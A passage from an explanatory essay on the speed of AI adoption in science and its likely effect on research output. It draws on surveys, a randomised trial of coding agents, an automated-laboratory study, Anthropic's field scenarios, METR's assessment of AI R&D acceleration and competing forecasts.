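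The analysis was fast but needed checking. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results favour the drug, but a laboratory might reasonably spend much more on following up the larger one. The two analyses used similar methods. The main difference was that the human also subtracted a background signal, but that signal was minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap.

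The team ended up with a drug, ripasudil, that makes one line of cells in a dish take up more beads. Ghareeb and colleagues say that even a definitive comparison with Y-27632 would require other doses and longer exposures. Ripasudil's safety record in the eye could get it to patients sooner, but doctors would still need to follow them long enough to see whether it slowed their vision loss.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

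Many scientists report that they now have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues analysed about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

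Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They spent most of that time on more research.

In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved verifying its output. Forty-six percent spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

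*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), which is based on an interview with Codreanu, reports that respondents in the health and life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. Gamble points out that in fields that study physical things, checking a model's output often means doing the experiment. If respondents counted bench work as checking, some of the checking time and some of the backlog reflect the same problem.

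All three lead authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, and Google sells Gemini. The seven hours is the scientists' own unverified estimate, and it leaves out people who saved no time. Hall notes that the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The finding about bottlenecks is less favorable to AI, but it also relies on what people remember about the past two years. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost staff or funding.

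Scientists used language models mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predicting, generating and classifying data. None of these main uses is bench work, which fits the scientists' own account. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) also shows uneven use across research tasks.

A simple model explains why more ideas need not mean more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory has h new hypotheses a year that are worth testing, has time to test c of them, and finds that a share p of those it tests are right. If h is greater than c, then

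growth of backlog per year = h − c

discoveries per year = p × c

If a laboratory has 25 ideas a year, tests 20 of them and succeeds in a tenth of its tests, it makes two discoveries a year and its backlog of untested ideas grows by five. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 a year, the laboratory still makes two discoveries, but the backlog grows by 80. To make more discoveries, it has to choose better ideas, which raises the share of tests that succeed (p), or test them faster, which raises the number it can test each year (c). If AI helped it choose well enough that 15 percent of its tests succeeded, it would make three discoveries a year.

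Some evidence suggests that AI can raise p. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. He chose two, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs work, chance would put both among Co-Scientist's three picks 30 percent of the time. Google DeepMind, which reports the case, makes Co-Scientist and had an incentive to pick a success.

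The survey did not measure p. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, the backlog is less of a loss, and the harder job is finding the good ones. The time saved could also raise c if scientists spend it at the bench, but not if they are waiting for cells to grow or an instrument to become free.

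Slow experiments may hold back AI systems as well as scientists. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where cheap automatic checks let a system learn from many attempts. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so an AI system has much less feedback to learn from.

### Data as a complement

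Specialised models also depend on laboratory work that other people did years earlier. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had spent five decades solving. At $100,000 each, 100,000 structures would have cost about $10 billion. Biologists could use AlphaFold for free because funders had already paid for the data.

Developers can usually build such a model only where data are plentiful, shared and consistent. Suppose 1,000 laboratories have each measured how strongly 100 compounds bind to a protein. Together, their 100,000 measurements might be enough to train a useful model. But if half of the laboratories are in drug companies that keep their results private, only 50,000 measurements are available. If the other laboratories worked at different temperatures and published only their successes, a model trained on their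 data may reflect the laboratories' practices more than the compounds' binding strength.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs so far have clustered in fields with strong existing data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in the fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models. This is what one would expect if data were scarcer than sophisticated models.

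In the adoption rule, data are part of C, the cost of complements, but no single laboratory can pay for a whole field's data. Until somebody does, the field's scientists have no tool to adopt, just as Southern farmers had no suitable hybrid corn to plant until breeders developed it for their region. A field with scattered data may therefore start using specialised models ten years after structural biology did, even if its scientists are just as keen.

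Language models need less of this preparation because they learn mostly from text, and they can help assemble data that already exist. Google DeepMind expects AI agents to extract and label data from old papers, and suggests that some analyses that now take years of doctoral work could run in days if agents had secure access to the right datasets. But agents can't extract measurements that nobody has made, so Google DeepMind also recommends that governments pay for new open datasets, which will take instruments and staff to collect.

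### Research moves towards the data

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who use it may drift towards those subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this drift in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, covering biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a small language model to recognise AI-based work from titles and abstracts, and it labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as AI-based.

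Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These are associations, and Hao's team says it can't fully establish cause and effect.

Part of the difference may come from how AI users are counted. If one AI paper is enough to count as a user, scientists who publish more have more chances to become one. For example, if every paper had a 0.75 percent chance of using AI, someone with 5 papers would have a 4 percent chance of counting as a user, and someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which partly answers this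 objection. But scientists who start out alike can still differ later in funding, ambition or the size of their laboratories.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how wide a region samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The region was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 smaller fields.

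The paper's abstract describes this as AI shrinking the volume of topics that scientists study, a broader claim than the measurement supports. The 4.63 percent is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a change in science over time. AI papers make up less than 1 percent of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. The effect could grow as AI-based papers become more common, unless AI also spreads to a wider range of subjects.

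The reason for the narrowing is more relevant to diffusion. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, early impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI. AI work moved disproportionately into areas with plenty of data, so the availability of data did seem to matter. AI adoption will presumably continue to look fast in those areas, and forecasts that extrapolate from them to the rest of science will be too optimistic.

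Most of the methods in their data are older forms of machine learning, which need a dataset for each problem. Preliminary results from the first years of language models look similar. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. It was trained on well-studied proteins but seems to have drawn biologists towards less familiar ones, though without a visible rise in early drug research. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, most scientists said AI had broadened research agendas in their field, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

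### Simulations and robots

Better simulations could let scientists skip some experiments. Gamble quotes Codreanu as saying that computational fields can already go from hypothesis to test entirely on a computer, though they may run short of computing power or good data. In other fields, simulations can at least rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them in the lab, which raises p. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that more complex experiments need more complex simulations, and the data to train them are hard to get. This makes simulations least useful for complex experiments, which are the ones scientists would most like to skip.

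Automated laboratories take the other route and raise c. The best measurements come from *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026). They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, owned by the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein they produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

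In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, or about 200 a day, which no team working by hand could easily match. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

The number of rounds was much less impressive, at six in six months, with the last three taking two months. Each recipe usually needed 20 hours to incubate, so six incubations in a row would take five days. Some of the remaining time presumably went on work that Smith and colleagues still did themselves. At first, identical recipes gave very different results, and staff had to change several of the stock solutions. They also wrote the robots' protocols, loaded the supplies and ordered ingredients that GPT-5 requested, although most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

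Robots therefore increased the number of tests in each round far more than the number of rounds. Larger rounds are ideal for finding the best of thousands of recipes, but they help less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, as in much of biology.

It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access and a paper describing the previous record. But staff had also just improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. When the team tried one of the better recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

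Mixing small amounts of liquid and measuring a glow the next day is nearly ideal work for a robot. Zou says automated laboratories can mostly do some kinds of chemistry, but that experiments with animals are much harder. Robots could probably run Robin's test, since it also used small wells and fluorescence, and they could try thousands of drugs at once. Preparing the cells would still take more than a week.

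Smith and colleagues expect automated experiments to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years. That seems plausible for suitable experiments, but someone has to build the automated laboratories first. Google DeepMind, which is investing in one itself, says they are still early in development and expects that no single institution can afford to build enough of them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network, less than the $128 million that the National Institutes of Health planned to spend on three cryo-EM centres.

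Automated laboratories are thus equipment-based techniques too, and they also need grants, suitable rooms and skilled staff. Remote access lets a scientist use one without paying F, much as sequencing centres did for DNA, but it doesn't create more machines. Even at Ginkgo, some incubations stretched from 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If thousands of scientists with AI-generated ideas began sending in experiments, the experiments would wait for robots instead of waiting in the scientists' own laboratories.

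Sequencing also provides the best reason for optimism, because its machines became thousands of times more productive within a few decades. If automated laboratories improve at anything like that rate, c could rise quickly for the experiments they can handle. The software that designs those experiments will probably still reach most scientists years before automated laboratories have enough capacity to serve them.

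## What the speed of adoption implies for total research output

How much a tool raises a field's total output depends on both how many researchers use it and how much of each project it speeds up. A tool can therefore reach most of the scientists who need it and still leave total output almost unchanged. AlphaFold came close to this in its effect on the number of experimental protein structures.

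### From one project to all of science

Suppose AI does a share s of the work on a project g times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − s) + s/g years, so it goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. An economist might spend half of a year-long project cleaning data and writing code. If an agent does that half ten times as fast, the project takes 0.55 years, a speed-up of 1.82. An agent that did it instantly would only double her speed, because the other six months of work would remain.

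If a share a of researchers adopt the tool and the others carry on as before, then

total output = 1 + a(speed-up − 1)

where 1 is the old level. The table uses g = 10.

| Share of the work AI speeds up (s) | Speed-up for an adopter | Total output at 30% adoption | Total output at 90% adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 2.28 | 4.84 |

Tripling adoption adds about 0.5 to output when AI speeds up 50 percent of the work, and about 2.6 when it speeds up 90 percent. Adoption speed therefore matters most where few bottlenecks remain. Removing bottlenecks can also raise output more than adding users. A field with 30 percent adoption produces more when AI speeds up 90 percent of the work than it would with 90 percent adoption and AI speeding up 50 percent.

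The time horizon matters too. Suppose 30 percent of researchers use a tool today, and adoption rises along an S-curve towards 100 percent at a speed b of either 0.5 or 1.5.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed of adoption (b) | Average output, first 2 years | Average output, first 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.77 | 4.25 |
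| 90% | 1.5 | 3.71 | 4.92 |

When AI speeds up 90 percent of the work, tripling the speed of adoption adds 34 percent to output over the first two years but only 16 percent over ten. The gain shrinks because, even on the slower path, 90 percent of researchers have adopted the tool after about six years. An error in the assumed adoption speed will therefore distort a forecast for 2028 more than one for the whole decade, unless adoption levels off at a low share of researchers.

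In the formula, a should include only regular users, since trying a chatbot once adds nothing to output. It should also be adopters' share of research rather than their share of researchers. If 30 percent of researchers adopt but they were already producing half of all results, the speed-up of 1.82 raises total output to 1.41 times its original level instead of 1.25. The researchers with the most to gain probably also adopt first, in which case tripling adoption would less than triple the gain.

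### Quality, duplication and changes of subject

The formula counts every finished project as equally valuable. In the example where output rises to 1.74, the total is worth only 1.37 if the additional projects are half as valuable as the old ones, perhaps because researchers had already picked the best questions. If a fifth of the additional projects instead repeat what somebody else has just done, the total is 1.59. Duplication could become more common if thousands of researchers ask the same few models what to study.

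Researchers may also change their subject to suit the tool. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pushing Claude towards the physics problems he had in mind and let it look for problems that suited its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up all over science, so Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the results were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, though a count of results would still have included them. Schwartz had to work with experts in each field to find questions they cared about.

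The speed-up formula can also underestimate the gain from AI, because a system that helps a laboratory choose better experiments raises the value of each result without making any step faster.

Scientists seem to distinguish between producing more and learning more. In Anthropic's survey of social scientists in early 2026, 88 percent gave a score above 5 out of 10 when asked whether AI makes researchers more productive at writing publishable papers. But 70 percent were less optimistic about its effect on their field than about its effect on paper-writing. Anthropic suggests they may fear that more papers will compete for the same readers, or that selective reporting and cautious, incremental work will increase. The scientists in OpenAI's study, by Liao and colleagues, were more hopeful. Of those surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, though the reason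 they gave most often was that research tasks would go faster.

### A randomised trial of coding agents

In the same survey, regular users of coding agents had posted about 75 percent more working papers than comparable researchers. A randomised trial has since tested how much of this kind of difference the tool causes. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers who hadn't adopted agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

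The researchers with free access started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but did not post or submit more papers. The earlier survey found a similar difference in projects, with users of agents starting about 10 percent more than other researchers. The survey's large difference in working papers did not reappear, so the kind of people who adopt agents early probably accounts for much of it.

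Six months is a short time in social science, and the additional projects may yet become papers. They may also remain unfinished, because an agent can help a researcher begin a third study while she is still revising the first two, but she has no more hours for revising than before. It is too early to tell from the trial which will happen.

The study also measured the effect of offering an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one if many people ignore the offer. In the group with free access, 34 percent used AI to clean data, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The figures were 42 and 35 percent for analysis, and 39 and 28 percent for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions. Removing the purchase cost F therefore raised AI use by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task. For each task, more than half of those with free access still did not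 use AI.

Agents still spread quickly. Regular use among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys doubled from 20 percent in March 2026 to 40 percent in October. With a ceiling of 100 percent, that implies a b of about 1.7, faster than hybrid corn in Iowa. At that rate, use would rise from 10 to 90 percent in 2.6 years. A lower ceiling would imply a higher b. These researchers had volunteered for a study of AI, so their colleagues probably use agents less. But the results together suggest that agents can spread through a field much faster than its output of papers grows.

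### Anthropic's scenarios for different fields

Forecasting research output from the speed of adoption requires knowing how much of each field's work AI can do. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure this. According to 박's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, the researchers examined 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code. They also surveyed 528 scientists.

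A language model labelled each session with a field and a task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields, with estimates of how long researchers spend on each task. Comparing the share of sessions with the share of research time shows where scientists use Claude more or less than expected.

| Type of task | Share of research time | Share of sessions in Claude's general apps | Share of Claude Code sessions |
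| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Relative to the time the work takes, scientists used Claude least for physical data collection, such as clinical and biochemical measurements. Hermle and colleagues also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task in theory. The top-rated 20% of tasks had a share of use two to four times their share of research time. The bottom 20%, which included most of the physical tasks, had almost no use.

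Research use of Claude centers on data analysis, but the surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as greater influences on their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). If they are right, AI is speeding up many hours of work without yet doing much for the steps that most influence whether a project succeeds.

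The differences between fields are just as large. Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, but their subject accounted for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of researchers, and their subject accounted for 15.2 percent of sessions. Chemistry and medicine had few sessions relative to their number of researchers. So the fields where AI can speed up the largest share of the work are also adopting it fastest, which will make total output rise sooner than separate averages for s and a would suggest. Suppose two fields are the same size, one with an s of 90 percent and 50 percent adoption, the other with an s of 50 percent and 10 percent adoption. Their combined output would be 2.11 times the old level, compared with 1.76 times if both had 30 percent adoption.

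Hermle and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how much AI could speed up research. 박 reports that output in statistics and computer science would be about twice as high with AI's current abilities, and up to 15 or 16 times as high if AI automated every non-physical step. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the multiples for current abilities as 2.02 in statistics and 1.96 in computer science. Gains would be lower in biology and chemistry, where laboratory work limits progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Hermle and colleagues present all these estimates as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as predictions.

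新智元 reports that AI, if researchers used it fully, could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38 percent. If those hours disappeared, projects would go 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast by the speed-up formula, with a median of 1.6. The doubling in statistics and computer science is therefore close to the top of the range.

A sixteenfold gain would cut research time to about 6 percent of the original. That is plausible for a statistician who works with existing data, but not for a cell biologist. In a field where the 28.6 percent of time spent gathering data was all bench work, automating everything else would make research at most 3.5 times as fast. 新智元's headline wrongly applies the sixteenfold figure to the world's research output.

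The current scenario also assumes that everyone uses AI fully. If only 40 percent of statisticians did, their field's output would be 1.41 times the old level instead of 2.02. Adoption would matter far more in the extreme scenario, where output would be 7 times the old level at 40 percent adoption and 14.5 times at 90 percent.

All of these estimates rely heavily on language models, which helped to build SciNet, labelled the sessions and assessed what AI can do. On artificial test transcripts, the labels were correct for 83 percent of fields but only 69 percent of tasks. Limiting the analysis to high-confidence labels barely changed the main correlations, so the broad pattern is probably right. The sessions came only from personal accounts, which excludes laboratories that use Claude through their institution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in high estimates, although reporting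 low use in laboratory fields doesn't help it sell products to chemists.

SciNet puts teaching, reviewing and other non-research work at 63.4 percent of researchers' time, a figure forecasters tend to overlook. If AI cut that work by a tenth and researchers put the time into research, they would have 17 percent more hours for it, and output could rise by about as much without any research step going faster. Universities might instead use the saved time to give researchers more students.

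### Forecasts that range from a few years to several decades

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) quote this in *AI in Science* as the optimistic end of the debate, but note that Amodei also emphasises bottlenecks.

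Amodei's forecast implies a tenfold speed-up. Even if every biologist adopted AI and it made every non-physical step instant, a speed-up that large would require the physical steps to take no more than a tenth of the original time. This looks impossible if AI is only a tool for today's laboratories, since Robin's cells needed more than a week to grow and mature before an afternoon's test. But Amodei has in mind AI systems that do biologists' work, deciding which experiments to run and directing people or robots to run them. These systems might also invent methods that need fewer or quicker experiments. Thousands of laboratories would not each have to learn to use a tool, so the usual delays in adoption barely affect his forecast.

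Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades because people, organisations and institutions change slowly, however fast the models improve. Electric motors, for example, raised factories' productivity only after owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. They cite an estimate that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

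The trial with social scientists contains evidence for both sides. Regular use doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with decades of slow adoption, at least for people who already write code. The lack of extra papers is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because they think output depends on how people reorganise their work after they adopt a tool. Their view will look less convincing for science if the treatment group is publishing noticeably more than the control group by 2028.

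Agrawal and colleagues place themselves between Amodei and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. His estimate was low partly because he expected slow adoption, with firms finding it profitable to automate only about a quarter of the tasks AI could affect in that time. He also left out any change AI might make to how science works, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within a decade. Leaving this out is hard to defend now that AI has produced major results in mathematics, though a proof may take many years to affect productivity, if it ever does.

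In their own model, new knowledge appears at the rate

Ȧ = ω × A × S

where A is the existing stock of knowledge, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. They split ω into four factors:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

The four factors stand for productivity in finding questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. A weakness in any of them lowers total output. But because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold even if testing doesn't improve. In the speed-up formula, by contrast, an unchanged step limits how much the whole project can speed up.

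The speed-up formula is more realistic when AI does the same work in less time, and the product when AI makes each experiment more likely to succeed. If better designs raised a laboratory's success rate from 10 to 50 percent, the laboratory would produce five times as much from the same number of tests. This kind of gain is also limited, since the success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues would consider a rise in the economy's annual growth from 2 to 4 percent transformational. At the higher rate, the economy would grow by 48 percent over ten years instead of 22 percent. In their model, the gain depends on scientists' expertise in using AI, so the learning cost L affects growth as well as adoption. They expect human judgment to remain essential for about the next ten years.

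| Forecast | Size of the change | Speed of adoption it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine progress about ten times as fast | Very fast, because AI systems do much of the work themselves |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Somewhere between Amodei and Acemoglu | As fast as scientists gain expertise in using AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large in the end, but spread over decades | Slow, because organisations have to change first |
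| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% higher productivity after ten years | About a quarter of affected tasks in ten years, with changes to science left out |

### AI research as the case with the fewest obstacles

If fast adoption speeds up research output anywhere, it should do so inside AI companies. Their staff use the newest models before anyone else, can judge many results automatically, and run experiments on computers, without cells, patients or telescopes.

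METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied whether this was happening at Anthropic. It took no payment and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

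Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

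*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. On that estimate, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, and AI made it roughly 1.6 times faster than that. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

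Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) finds this conclusion convincing, but points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

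In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. So if this estimate and METR's are both roughly right, AI must also be speeding up work that people still lead.

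Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do almost all of it by the end of that year. The second prediction is much less certain because the early part of a curve is weak evidence of where it will level off. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

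### Why a tenfold gain for researchers may only double progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons. Companies train them with more computing power, and researchers find better algorithms. If these contribute c and m to yearly progress, the total is c + m. Doubling the total without adding computing power any faster means raising m to c + 2m, which is

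2 + c/m

times its old value. If algorithms contribute twice as much as computing power, the factor is 2.5, and if the two contribute equally it is 3. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour:

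progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Speeding up this progress two- or threefold without more experiments then takes four to nine times as much labour. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI makes each researcher about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a similar factor of about 12, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

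When g = 10, a speed-up of 2 implies that s is only 56 percent. Even in AI research, a tenfold gain for researchers would have about the same effect as making slightly more than half of the work ten times faster. Experiments that need scarce computing power seem to slow AI researchers much as waiting for cells to grow slows biologists.

The two models give similar estimates for today but very different ones for the future. If AI made researchers 100 times as fast instead of 10, the speed-up formula with s at 56 percent would give progress 2.2 times as fast as before AI. Cotra's formulas would give 5.5 to 7 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra's formulas are closer to the truth if more thinking can substitute for experiments by helping researchers choose better ones and learn more from each. But if every new idea needs a large test run, however carefully researchers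 think about it, progress will soon reach a limit.

### How far the case generalises

Gains in other fields should be smaller for now. Almost everyone at Anthropic can use its latest models, including ones the public can't yet buy, so a is close to 1. Ordinary scientists get new models later and have far less computing power to run them. METR also measured scores on tasks with clear answers, which are narrower than discovery and easier to automate.

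Statistics, computer science and the computational parts of physics and biology resemble AI research most closely. The 1.96 scenario for computer science is close to METR's 1.9, but this is at best weak confirmation, because the 1.96 is an estimate of what full use of AI could do for a field's output, while the 1.9 is a measure of how quickly one company's models improve. In chemistry or medicine, a company-wide rollout of the same tools would remove most of the delay in adoption but would not speed up the experiments.

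AI research can still affect those fields indirectly by producing better tools. If the next models raise s, the share of a project that AI can speed up, from 50 to 70 percent and g stays at 10, the overall speed-up rises from 1.82 to 2.70. A forecast that keeps today's s will then be too low even if it predicts adoption correctly.

Scientists also lose more by using old models when AI improves faster. Trišović and colleagues found a lag of three years or more in published papers. If models now improve twice as fast as before, a three-year lag puts scientists as far behind as a six-year lag used to. Nearly every scientist in a field could therefore be using some form of AI while the field misses most of the possible gain in output, because they are using old models or using new ones only as chatbots.
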